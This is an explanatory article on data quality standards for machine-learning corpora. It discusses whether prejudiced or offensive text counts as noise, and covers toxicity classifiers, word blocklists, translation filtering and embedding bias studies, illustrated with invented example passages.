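# Data quality standards for machine learning corpora containing prejudiced or offensive speech

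## What is a training corpus, and what is noise in one?

A training corpus is a collection of text from which a machine-learning model learns language. Its curators, meaning anyone who decides what goes into it, follow data quality standards, which are rules about such things as a text's language, its length and how many copies to keep. Most of these rules cause little argument, except those about offensive and prejudiced text. Offensive text is text that many readers find insulting, obscene or hateful, whatever its purpose. Prejudiced text expresses or assumes a demeaning view of a social group, with or without rude words. Few developers want a model that produces either kind unprompted, but people write, quote, study and argue against such text, so it is also part of the language the model is meant to learn. Curators have often treated offensive text as noise, alongside broken scans and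 empty filler. Judging whether it is noise requires knowing how a model uses a corpus and what the undisputed kinds of noise look like.

### Learning by prediction

A language model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Training software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and feeds them to the model in order. Given "The court adjourned until", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.2 to "Monday", 0.1 to "the", and almost 0 to "banana". The software then looks up the token that actually follows and computes a penalty, the loss, equal to −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss. It repeats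 this process across trillions of tokens.

The training formula does not measure whether text is true, polite or legible. It makes whatever comes next in the corpus more probable in that context, whether that is a slur or "tbe" where a scanner misread "the". In this basic form of training, curators steer the model by choosing which passages go in and how often. The model can also reproduce some passages word for word. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found that over 1% of the tokens a model produced without any prompt belonged to sequences it had memorised from its corpus.

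### From the web to a corpus

Most of the text comes from the web, and the usual starting point is Common Crawl, a small nonprofit whose software automatically visits web pages and stores copies for anyone to use. Common Crawl says its archive for November 2026 alone contains 2.2 billion pages. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in because researchers who study it need it, and AI developers therefore train on filtered versions of the archive. The archive is also not a representative sample of the web, since the crawler favours sites that many other sites link to, and English predominates.

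In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how they filtered the training data for a family of models, and they also released the data. They began with 104 Common Crawl archives. They used software to strip out the page markup and treated the text from each web address as one document. They then applied simple rules to discard addresses on a list of spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, and documents full of symbols or internal repetition. A language-identification classifier selected the English documents. The researchers then deduplicated these, removing exact copies first and then pages that differed only in, say, a header.

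| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Starting collection | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of passages repeated across the collection | 9.7 billion |

Fewer than 4% of the documents remained. The team then sorted these by topic and quality score, and drew on them in chosen proportions. Other pipelines run the steps in a different order. *CuraWeb* (2026) first removed exact copies, which cut the corpus from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. It then applied its list of spam and adult sites, which removed about 5% of the remaining documents. The share of a corpus that a filter removes therefore depends partly on which filters ran before it, so these percentages are hard to compare between projects.

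### Pretraining and post-training

Training on this mass of text is called pretraining. It is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training comes later and shapes how the model behaves, for instance whether it answers a question or continues it with more questions. Many developers now add a shorter stage between the two, called midtraining, that uses more selective data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives Olmo 3's totals as 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in midtraining and 45 billion in post-training, which is less than 1% of the pretraining total.

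Post-training data also differ in form from pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed most of the Olmo 3 recipe, training its models first to imitate 2.1 million example responses and then on 150,000 pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected. The full recipe adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for answers that pass a check. A rude reply can be the rejected half of a pair, and training then pushes the model away from it. Ordinary pretraining has no rejected examples, so the model learns to predict any passage that isn't removed from the corpus.

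### Noise that nobody defends

*Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (Borenstein, 2025) points out that language processing has no agreed definition of noise. The classical idea comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, in which noise is a random disturbance to a message between sender and receiver. For a corpus, a workable definition of noise is material that does not carry the information the corpus is meant to provide. What counts as noise therefore depends on the corpus's purpose, though some material is noise for almost any purpose.

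Bad scans are the clearest case of noise. Optical character recognition, the software that turns a picture of a page into text, confuses letters and drops words. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes OCRerrcr, a tool for finding such errors. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) measured the damage in a corpus of Polish from before 1918, using four simple tests for oddities such as a digit stuck to a letter or a longish word with no vowel. The tests flagged 1.83% of the words in the scanned documents and 0.26% of the words in a set of clean transcriptions, so the estimate of real corruption is the difference, 1.57%. This is probably too low, since an error like "tbe" for "the" would pass all four tests. Even the worst document had only about a fifth of its words flagged. Throwing out whole documents would have discarded far more good text than bad, so the project filters single lines instead.

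A page in Portuguese is noise only in a corpus meant for another language. Language classifiers make mistakes, so a curator must decide how much certainty to require. C4, a widely used English corpus built from the April 2019 crawl, kept a page only if the classifier gave at least a 0.99 probability that it was English. *CuraWeb* kept anything above 0.5. *CORTEX* (2026) uses three passes: a fast filter for the obvious cases, a more careful classifier, and a quality model that gives lower scores to any foreign text the first two missed. Language and scanning errors can also accumulate in one document. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that the website contributing the most text to C4 was Google's patent archive, where some older foreign patents had gone through character recognition and then machine translation.

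*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that describes the C4 corpus, lists "offensive language, placeholder text, source code, etc." as material unlikely to help. Placeholder text is the mock Latin, beginning "lorem ipsum", that designers use to fill a page until the real text is ready. C4's makers deleted every page containing that phrase, which presumably also removed a few articles about typography. They dropped any page with a curly bracket too, because the bracket usually meant program code. Six years later, when developers wanted models that could program, Ettinger and colleagues included 409 billion tokens of code, nearly 7% of their pretraining mix.

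Repeated text can also be noise, depending on what is repeated and how often. Lee and colleagues found a 61-word sentence promoting wedding designs 61,036 times in C4. The sentence is legible English, and one copy would do no harm. The harm comes from the number of copies, since models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages ten times less often. The Olmo 3 team removed duplicates but then deliberately put some of the best-scoring documents back in up to seven times. A curator may therefore want to repeat good documents a few times.

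### Errors in labels

All of these cases concern raw text, which has no labels. Labelled data, which developers use to train and test classifiers, pairs each text with a judgement such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Raw text contains an error when it departs from what the author wrote or the printer printed. A labelled record can be wrong even when its text is perfect, because the label does not fit. In a corpus for training a hate-speech detector, a vicious comment labelled "hateful" is a sound record. The same comment labelled "not hateful" is an error, and so is a soup recipe labelled "hateful".

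According to Borenstein, wrong labels arise when annotators lack the expertise a task needs, or when a developer saves money by having a model do the labelling. Borenstein also counts disagreement between annotators as wrong labelling, though whether disagreement is a mistake at all is disputed. In a pretraining corpus, the vicious comment has no label that could be wrong, so anyone who calls it an error there must mean something other than a labelling mistake.

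### Toxicity scores and thresholds

Nobody can read billions of documents, so curators who want to remove offensive text often use a classifier trained on labelled comments. The classifier gives each text a toxicity score, usually from 0 to 1, that estimates how likely readers are to find it rude, hateful or threatening. The curator then removes every text that scores above a chosen threshold. For most of the past decade, the standard source of these scores was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

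Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's toxicity scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, a far different proportion from that in any real corpus. A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object to a text, or that the text is 70% as toxic as possible. They add that researchers often chose thresholds such as 0.7 ad hoc and did not report the choice. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested five thresholds between 0.3 and 0.95 in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, and they note that "toxic" in their experiments means only that a document triggered the classifier.

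Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, and careful readers would call 50 of them offensive. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter removes 60 documents, 35 offensive and 25 acceptable. The 25 acceptable documents it removes are false positives, and the 15 offensive documents it misses are false negatives. To catch more of those 15, the curator lowers the threshold to 0.3. The filter now removes 190 documents and misses only 3 offensive ones, but 143 of the 190 are acceptable. It catches 12 more offensive documents but also removes 118 more acceptable ones. Because acceptable documents far outnumber offensive ones, even a small error rate among them produces many false positives. These counts also depend on the careful readers agreeing about which documents are offensive.

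### Seven passages

The passages below are invented, as are the Tarvish people they mention and the slur "tarvo", which is meant to have the force of a real slur.

1. A scan of an old newspaper: "Tbe jndge adj0urned tlie hearin9 nntil Mond^y."
2. An advertisement that appears on 40,000 web pages: "Book your spring flight to the coast today and save 20%!"
3. A comment on a forum, addressed to a Tarvish user: "Go home, you filthy tarvo."
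4. A court judgment: "The defendant shouted, 'Go home, you filthy tarvo.' The court finds that this amounted to harassment."
5. A message from one Tarvish friend to another: "Morning, my tarvo! I saved you a seat."
6. A sentence from an essay: "The Tarvish are generous hosts, but they do not have the temperament to practise medicine."
7. A sentence from a translated novel: "The filthy tarvos next door moved out on Friday." The original says only that the Tarvish neighbours moved out on Friday.

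Tests for scanning errors would catch the first passage, and deduplication would cut the second to a single copy. A toxicity filter that recognized the word would very likely remove the forum comment, but it might misjudge the others. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective flagged slurs that members of the insulted group had reclaimed, scored replies opposing hatred as hateful, and missed hatred that depended on background knowledge. A filter that made the same errors might wrongly remove the greeting, and possibly the judgment, and would probably miss the sentence about medicine.

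The translation is the strangest of the seven. It is legible English and appears only once, so the fault can be found only by checking the original. If a toxicity filter removed it, it would do so because of the insult, just as it would if the novelist had written those words. Which of the seven are noise, and in a corpus built for what purpose?

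## Is prejudiced text an error in the data?

A curator who calls a passage "bad data" may mean any of four things. The passage may inaccurately record what its author wrote. It may say something false. It may hurt its readers or the group it describes. Or it may be accurate, true and harmless but unsuitable for this particular corpus.

### Four questions

Each complaint calls for different evidence. To find out whether a record is faithful, a curator compares it with the printed page or the original book. To find out whether a claim is true, the curator has to look beyond the text altogether. Harm depends on who reads a passage and on what a model trained on it goes on to do. Nobody can judge suitability until somebody has said what the corpus is for. For the seven invented passages, the answers come out roughly like this:

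| Passage | Faithful record? | True? | Harmful? | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled scan | No | Probably, once repaired | No | Almost nothing, except work on scanning errors |
| Flight advertisement | Yes | Perhaps, while the sale lasted | No | Most web corpora, in one copy |
| Forum comment | Yes | Mostly an insult, so little to check | Yes | Training a hate-speech detector |
| Court judgment | Yes | Yes | Slightly, if the slur upsets a reader | Legal and general corpora |
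| Greeting between friends | Yes | Nothing to check | No | A corpus of conversation |
| Sentence about medicine | Yes | No | Yes | Studying or rebutting prejudice |
| Translated novel | Not of the original | Fiction | Yes | English fiction, but not translation |

A curator in a hurry could delete both the garbled newspaper scan and the essay's sentence about medicine as bad data, even though they get opposite answers to the questions about fidelity, truth and harm. The curator could repair the scan by checking the original newspaper. The sentence needs a different remedy because the original essay contains the same words, and its author meant them.

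Whether the sentence in the novel is an error depends on what the text is supposed to record. It is an exact sample of published English, because the translator did write those words, but it mistranslates the original. Removing the slur from the court judgment would make the record less accurate, because the judge was reporting what the defendant shouted.

### What word statistics preserve

Much of the case against treating prejudice as noise rests on an experiment with word embeddings. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, and words that appear in similar contexts in a corpus get vectors that point in similar directions. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) used an existing embedding called GloVe, which was trained on 840 billion tokens from Common Crawl and assigns 300 numbers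 to each of 2.2 million distinct tokens.

The researchers borrowed their design from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words into pairs of categories. People sort faster when the pairing feels natural to them, as "rose" does with pleasant words. An embedding has no reaction time, so the researchers used the cosine of the angle between two words' directions, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. To test the link between gender and careers, they took eight male names, eight female names, eight career words such as "salary" and eight family words such as "wedding". Each name gets a score:

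s(name) = average cosine with the career words − average cosine with the family words

Suppose "Paul" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the career words and 0.22 with the family words. Its score is 0.08. If "Amy" has 0.20 and 0.25, its score is −0.05. The effect size then compares the two groups of names:

effect size = (average score of male names − average score of female names) ÷ standard deviation of all sixteen scores

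The effect size in these tests cannot exceed 2, and in the career test it was 1.81. Randomly regrouping the words would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times. In a test that used words such as "uncle" and "aunt" instead of names, the male words were more closely associated with science and the female words with the arts, with an effect size of 1.24. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, and European American names were closer to them than African American names were. These effect sizes cannot be compared with those from the human tests, because the "subjects" here are words, not people.

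The researchers then tested whether the same embedding also reflected facts. They scored 50 occupations by how much closer each lay to female words than to male ones. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015 American labour statistics. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with 1990 census figures was 0.84. A different embedding method trained on Google News also gave significant results in every test, so the associations don't come only from the rougher parts of the web.

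If prejudice in text were random noise, most of it should cancel out over 840 billion tokens. Instead, the associations point the same way as people's reaction times, and the ones about jobs match employment statistics. This is good evidence against random noise but weaker evidence against noise of every kind, because errors can also be systematic, as when a scanner always reads "the" as "tbe".

The embedding's occupation scores match a fact about workplaces, but its scores for African American names reflect only the biases of the people who wrote the text. Caliskan and colleagues call the associations "accurate imprints of our historic biases", meaning that they are accurate about the biases, not about the groups. They also show how an accurate imprint can do harm. A crude program that rates film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of each word would score the same review lower if it mentioned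 African American names instead of European American ones.

The exact effect sizes should be treated with some caution, partly because they rest on only eight names per group. According to *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023), studies of this kind usually rely on short word lists, and many include no neutral words for comparison. This objection applies less to the job correlation, because it compares the embedding with a count made by someone else.

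In Princeton University's *Biased bots*, Narayanan concluded that developers should "treat biases as part of the language" and decide explicitly which of them a system may act on. On this view, the corpus describes how people write, and developers decide separately how the system behaves.

A second kind of evidence comes from removing offensive text. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) removed the toxic posts from a sample of 5 million American political tweets and measured how the mix of meanings changed. The mix shifted not only because rude words were gone, but also because some topics disappeared with them. In a later version of the study, Habibi and colleagues put the shift at about the size of deleting 4 of 67 topics at random. Deleting a random selection of tweets would have left the mix roughly the same. The result shows that the toxic tweets carried information, but not whether a given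 corpus needs that information. Deleting every flight advertisement from a web corpus would also shift its meaning, and few people would object.

### When the data are right and the world is not

In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) argue that one source of harm would remain even if a dataset were perfectly measured and sampled. They call it historical bias, a mismatch between the world as it is, or was, and the values that people want a model to carry forward.

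Suresh and Guttag give the example of an image search for chief executives. In 2018 women led 5% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Search results in which 5% of the pictures showed women would be accurate, but they might also lead people to think that executives are men. Google changed its results to show more women. No measurement could have established that it should, and Suresh and Guttag say that such decisions should involve the people they affect.

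"A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle" separates historical bias from two problems in the data itself. Representation bias arises when a dataset has too few examples of some group. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, came from the United States and only 1% from China. Measurement bias arises when a dataset records a stand-in for what matters, such as arrests in place of crimes.

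The distinction affects what a developer should do next. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector often misses women's smiles. She adds more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague has a program that predicts which job candidates are suitable, and it rates women lower. He adds more records of women, but nothing changes because the human ratings the program learns from are skewed, and more data of the same kind repeats the skew. Similarly, when a corpus faithfully records prejudice, better scanners and larger crawls make the record more accurate but don't remove the prejudice.

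However, the argument covers less of text than it first seems to. The 5% figure was true of the world, but the claim that the Tarvish lack the temperament for medicine is false. Only the fact that someone believed it is part of "the world as it is". No web corpus is close to a perfect sample either, so historical bias is never the only kind present.

### The case for calling it noise

The opposing case starts from the premise that what counts as noise depends on a corpus's purpose. A company building a reading tutor for children can reasonably treat the forum comment as noise because it contains nothing the company wants.

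This is right, but the judgment depends on both the comment and the tutor. Other corpora are defective because they contain too little abuse. Khan (2021), in *It ain't all good*, a dissertation on abuse detection, describes how Wulczyn and colleagues collected comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to study personal attacks. Fewer than 1% of a random sample of 37,611 comments were attacks, so the team added 78,126 comments by users against whom moderators had already taken action. This raised the share to 16.9%.

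Text is harder to judge by purpose in general pretraining corpora, because their makers seldom state a purpose narrow enough to exclude anything. A prejudiced forum comment belongs in a corpus meant for predicting English as people write it. It may not belong in one meant for producing a courteous assistant, but many patents and sonnets don't clearly belong there either. A curator who appeals to purpose has to state the purpose and apply it to inoffensive text as well.

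Another reason to remove prejudiced claims is that they are often false. In a corpus of textbook facts, the sentence about medicine is an error in the same sense as a wrong boiling point. In a general corpus, however, a rule against false statements would also remove novels, outdated astronomy and every article that quotes a myth to refute it. It would miss "Go home", which is a command and so neither true nor false, and prejudice that consists entirely of true sentences. A newspaper that accurately reported every theft by a Tarvish suspect and none by anyone else would still leave its readers with a false belief.

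The objection about speakers is stronger. Some people are far more heavily represented on the web than others. Suppose 50 people in a population of 1,000 think the Tarvish unfit for medicine. If each of them writes ten posts saying so, and everyone else writes one post about something else, 500 of the 1,450 posts express the prejudice. That is about a third of the posts, though only 5% of the people hold the view. The collection badly distorts the population's opinions even though every post accurately records its author's words.

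That is an error of the kind Suresh and Guttag call representation bias. The error is in the proportions, not in any single post. Counting each person equally would reduce the prejudiced share of the corpus to 5%, not to zero. Deleting all 500 posts would also misrepresent the population. The curator may still want to delete them, but for a reason other than accuracy.

### Dirt

The anthropologist Mary Douglas described dirt as matter out of place, which offers a way to think about removal that doesn't depend on the thing removed. Soil is unremarkable in a flowerbed but counts as dirt on a carpet. In her account, dirt exists only because somebody has put things in an order that leaves something out. Discard Studies' *No insides on the outsides* (2019) applies her argument to the people who remove posts from social media, one of whom described the job as cleaning up the dirt.

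Khan, who publishes as Zeerak Talat and has worked on this idea with the media scholar Nanna Thylstrup, applies it to software. Khan describes automated moderation as a filter that maintains a "sanitised environment", arranged around the experience of some people at the expense of others, who are often already marginalised. The greeting between Tarvish friends shows how that could happen. It is in place between the two of them, but becomes dirt when a filter built around other people's conversations detects only the slur.

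Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie observe in *Health and toxicity in content moderation* that people justify removals by calling content "toxic" but rarely examine what the word means. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *What content is "toxic" enough to justify removal?* describes a study, led by Aviv Barnoy, that defines toxicity as a breach of conversational norms. Those norms depend on the setting, but a passage in a corpus can appear with no record of who was talking to whom, so whoever scores it has to guess which norms applied.

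The dirt argument supports the view that noise is relative, since what counts as out of place depends on an order that someone chose. It does not support the stronger claim that prejudiced text is bad data in itself. The argument is weak because it fits every rejection equally well. "Tbe jndge" is also out of place, but nobody needs to ask whose interests its removal serves. The forum comment also still hurts its target after a reader understands that dirt is relative. Douglas's idea is most useful for raising the question of who arranged the corpus and for whom, but answering it still requires looking at harms and purposes.

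### Separate boxes on the form

People who document datasets have mostly treated error and offence as separate questions. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that the makers of a dataset fill in a questionnaire, called a datasheet, and publish it with the data. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of multilingual language models, reproduces the questions. One is "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" Another is whether the dataset contains data that, if someone viewed it directly, "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety".

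When asked about errors in its data, the Salamandra team mentioned duplicates that appear in more than one format. When asked about offensive content, it wrote that web text may contain too much pornography, and that filtering strictly enough to catch it all might harm certain demographic groups. DeepMind's researchers answered the question about offensive content in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), saying that they had chosen not to filter it out of the corpus for their model Gopher. They argued that some applications need a model that can recognise such text, and that filtering can introduce new biases against marginalised groups. They did remove web pages that a safe-search tool flagged as adult.

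*Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (2023) is a harder test of the distinction between offensive content and error, because its template is meant to catalogue everything that can go wrong when researchers measure something with data from online platforms. It too has a separate question about whether the content could cause psychological distress.

The datasheet has separate questions about errors and offensive content, but that doesn't prove that the same text can't be both. The question about offence also covers only people who look at the data, such as annotators, and not what a model might learn from it.

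An audit of multilingual corpora shows the same separation at the level of single sentences. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, recruited 51 volunteers to inspect samples of up to 100 lines from each of 205 corpora, which came from five public datasets. Three of the datasets hold parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations. The volunteers gave each line a code. It could be correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all, and a pair of sentences could also be an incorrect translation. Separately, they flagged anything offensive or pornographic. These are the average percentages, with each language counting equally:

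| | CCAligned | ParaCrawl | WikiMatrix | OSCAR | mC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 29.25 | 76.14 | 23.74 | 87.21 | 72.40 |
| Incorrect translation | 29.46 | 19.17 | 68.18 | – | – |
| Wrong language | 9.44 | 3.43 | 6.08 | 6.26 | 15.98 |
| Not language | 31.42 | 1.13 | 1.60 | 6.54 | 11.40 |
| *Flagged offensive* | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| *Flagged pornographic* | 5.30 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

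The first four rows add up to about 100% in every column, so they must include the flagged lines. A pornographic sentence in good Latvian with a good translation counts as correct. The categories also separate usefulness from error, since even text that raters thought "technically correct but generally not very useful" counts as correct.

Errors and offensive content still often occurred together. In the sample of English paired with Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, only 2 lines in 100 were correct and 24 were pornographic, so at least 22 of the pornographic lines were also incorrect.

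The very low figures for offensive text are probably underestimates. The written notes for raters explain each error code but don't define "offensive". Some volunteers relied on dictionaries and web searches to rate text in languages they could not speak, which is enough to spot a string of product codes but not to catch an insult. Pages containing words on a blocklist had also already been removed from mC4.

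Some of the faults that the audit found are unrelated to offence or truth. In one translation pair, the English sentence names Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom, while the Dutch sentence names Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. The translation is wrong, even though both sentences were true when the audit came out and are presumably faithful copies of what somebody wrote.

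### An insult on one side only

Errors involving offensive language are easiest to identify in translation data, because each sentence can be checked against its counterpart in the other language. If one sentence contains a slur and the other does not, the translation is probably poor. A model trained on such pairs may learn to add insults when it translates.

Meta faced this problem when it built a single translation model for 202 languages, described in *No Language Left Behind* (2022). The researchers wanted to remove sentence pairs whose two halves did not match in toxicity, a condition they called toxicity imbalance. They did not want to remove every offensive sentence, since a translator must be able to translate what people say, including "Do not make jokes about the Holocaust or the Nazis".

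They first compiled lists of obscenities, insults, slurs and sexual terms in 200 languages, with a median of 143 entries. Software counts how many different listed items appear in each half of a pair, and the proposed filter discards the pair if the counts differ by more than one. For example, the filter keeps a vicious comment if it and its translation each contain two listed items, but discards a pair with two listed insults on one side and none on the other. In a sample of unbalanced pairs, the team found that many were misaligned, and that the offensive content was most often missing entirely from one half.

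The translated novel shows how the rule can miss prejudice added in translation. "The filthy tarvos next door" adds two insulting words to the original. If the list contains both "filthy" and "tarvos", the difference is two and the filter removes the pair. If it contains only the slur, the difference is one and the filter keeps the pair. If it contains "tarvo" but not the plural, the software finds nothing, because it matches only whole words. And if a translator turned "few Tarvish practise medicine" into "the Tarvish do not have the temperament to practise medicine", no word list would catch the change.

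Meta's researchers accepted such misses in exchange for fewer false positives. On a test set of English comments, flagging those with one listed item caught 71% of the toxic comments, and 63% of the flagged comments were toxic. Requiring two items raised the share of flagged comments that were toxic to 88%, but caught only 20% of the toxic comments. In other languages, the two-item version caught 3% on average. The researchers machine-translated the test comments for that last figure, so the test itself may have caused some of the misses.

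Filtering had mixed results. The team trained models with and without a filtering process that included the toxicity rule, then counted the listed items in the models' translations of the same test sentences. The count fell from 33 to 22 for English into Samoan, and from 138 to 136 for English into Twi, a language of Ghana. It rose from 14 to 22 for English into Venetian, even though overall translation quality improved. The process also discarded about half of the Samoan pairs. Toxicity imbalance can hardly account for so many, so the other filters probably contributed to the lower Samoan count.

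*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) isolates the effect of the rule better. For each of eight language pairs, the researchers trained one model on unfiltered data and three on data that excluded badly unbalanced sentence pairs, all unbalanced pairs, or all toxic pairs. Removing all unbalanced pairs eliminated the vast majority of the toxic words that the detector found in the translations, and removing all toxic pairs lowered the count further. General quality scores barely changed, but they are a poor measure of whether a model can still translate an insult that is in the source text.

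*MADLAD-400* (2023) reports that Google researchers tried the same word-list filter while building a multilingual corpus and found it unusable in most cases. It removed a lot of pornography in Chinese and Korean, but in most other languages it removed sentences containing harmless words spelled like listed ones. In Urdu, Persian, Indonesian and others, it removed translations of the Qur'an because the lists included words for mercy, purity and unbeliever.

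Meta's team also made an exception to its principle for training pairs produced by back-translation, in which a model translates ordinary web sentences to create the missing half. The web sentences included so much pornography and abuse that the team filtered out toxic material even when it appeared on both sides. This filtering went beyond correcting mismatched pairs.

Prejudice can also make a translation wrong even when it contains no offensive words. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". When the embedding study came out, Princeton University noted that Google Translate rendered "o bir doktor" as "he is a doctor" and "o bir hemşire" as "she is a nurse". The Turkish sentences don't specify anyone's sex, so the English adds information. No toxicity list would catch this error, and the system may have learned it entirely from correct translations.

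## How do curators find and remove offensive text?

In a translation corpus, curators can check an insult against the sentence it translates. Most corpora offer no such comparison, so curators have to judge a document by its words or by where it came from, using methods cheap enough to run on billions of documents. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, looked for these methods in 55 technical reports on English language models, most of which they found through public leaderboards. They sorted the methods into eight strategies:

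| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Use only collections that researchers already trust | BERT |
| Document seeding | Collect pages that people have recommended, such as links with at least three upvotes on Reddit | GPT-3 |
| Quality classifier | Remove pages that differ too much from chosen good sources | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove pages that a classifier flags as toxic | Dolma |
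| Word rules | Remove pages that contain listed words | C4 |
| Address blocklist | Remove pages from listed websites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | Ask people to choose sources or label examples | BLOOM |
| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own definition of harm | Gemini |

Developers often combine several of these. Google's Gemma models, for example, appear in the survey under both word rules and toxicity classifiers.

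### Sources and addresses

The simplest way to avoid offensive text is to collect from places that publish little of it. Google trained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia and a collection of books, and applied no filter. But trusted collections are small compared with the web, and they contain prejudice too, as the embedding trained on Google News showed.

Address blocklists apply the same idea to a web crawl by excluding known bad sites. One popular set, UT1, exists mainly to control internet access in schools. Fabrice Prigent updates it two or three times a week, and its adult section has about 3.7 million entries. Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, used that section when building a new version of OSCAR, a multilingual corpus. They labelled the matching pages but kept them so that users could decide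 whether to delete them. The developers of a German model for mobile phones, described in *From Data to Device* (2026), use UT1 to exclude pages outright. They also apply its sections on advertising, malware and fake news.

Some curators look for banned words in a document's web address. Ettinger and colleagues removed 2.3 billion documents from the Olmo 3 pool this way, or 0.9% of it. The step took less than 2% of their processing time, whereas picking out the English documents took 14%. They matched fragments of words as well as whole words, which catches more sites but needs a carefully chosen list, because a rule that banned "sex" anywhere in an address would block the website of Essex County Council.

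A blocklist of site addresses works well against a site devoted to pornography, but if the hostile comment and the greeting between Tarvish friends appear on the same forum, it can only keep both or remove both. It would also let through the sentence claiming that the Tarvish are unfit for medicine if a respectable magazine had published it.

### A word list, run by hand

C4's makers deleted every page containing any entry on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Suppose such a list contains only "tarvo" and "tarvos". A program puts each passage in lower case, splits it into words and looks up each one. A greeting that starts "Morning, my tarvo" becomes "morning", "my", "tarvo" and so on, and the program finds a match at the third word.

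| Passage | Match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled scan | None | Kept |
| Flight advertisement | None | Kept |
| Forum comment | "tarvo" | Removed |
| Court judgment | "tarvo" | Removed |
| Greeting between friends | "tarvo" | Removed |
| Sentence about medicine | None | Kept |
| Translated novel | "tarvos" | Removed |

Three of the seven passages demean the Tarvish: the forum comment, the sentence about medicine and the line in the novel. The list catches two of these, but it also removes the judgment and the greeting. It would miss the slur if a scanner misread it as "tarv0". C4's rule deletes whole pages, so one word quoted by the judge would remove the entire forty-page judgment.

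According to Dodge and colleagues, the compilers of C4's blocklist originally wanted to keep "bad" words out of the suggestions that a search engine offers while people type. The list includes "porn" and "sex" as well as slurs. A false positive does almost no harm in autocompletion, since anyone who wants the word can finish typing it, but in C4 it deletes a page.

Dodge and colleagues also made a version of C4 without the word rule. It had 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, compared with 365 million and 156 billion in the version with the rule. The rule removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the length of the pages that stayed, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. When the researchers grouped a sample of 100,000 deleted pages by topic, only 31% fell into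 largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word blocklists on web corpora.

Filtering with a different word list produces different errors. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested HateBase, a lexicon of racist and misogynist terms, using a version that other researchers had already refined. The five entries that matched most often in their web sample included "slave" and "married to".

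### Toxicity classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples which words and phrases tend to appear in offensive text, so curators do not have to list them. *Dolma* (2024), which presents an open English corpus of three trillion tokens, trained two classifiers on forum comments that Jigsaw had published with labels such as "threat", "insult" and "obscene". One detects hate. The other, named "NSFW" (not safe for work), targets toxic comments that are obscene or mention sex, so sexual writing without abuse can pass.

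Both use FastText, which is fast enough for a corpus of this size because it does very little with each document. It turns every word into a vector, averages the vectors and applies a simple formula to the average to produce a score. Developers can include short word sequences in the average, but FastText otherwise ignores word order. The court judgment contains the forum comment word for word, so only the legal vocabulary around the insult can lower the judgment's score. In a long judgment, one quoted insult would barely change the average. For the same reason, FastText could miss a sincere insult in a long, polite page.

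Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API scores only the first 501 characters of a text, perhaps 80 words of English, and that its published documentation doesn't mention this limit. Its scores also vary between languages. In one test, it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

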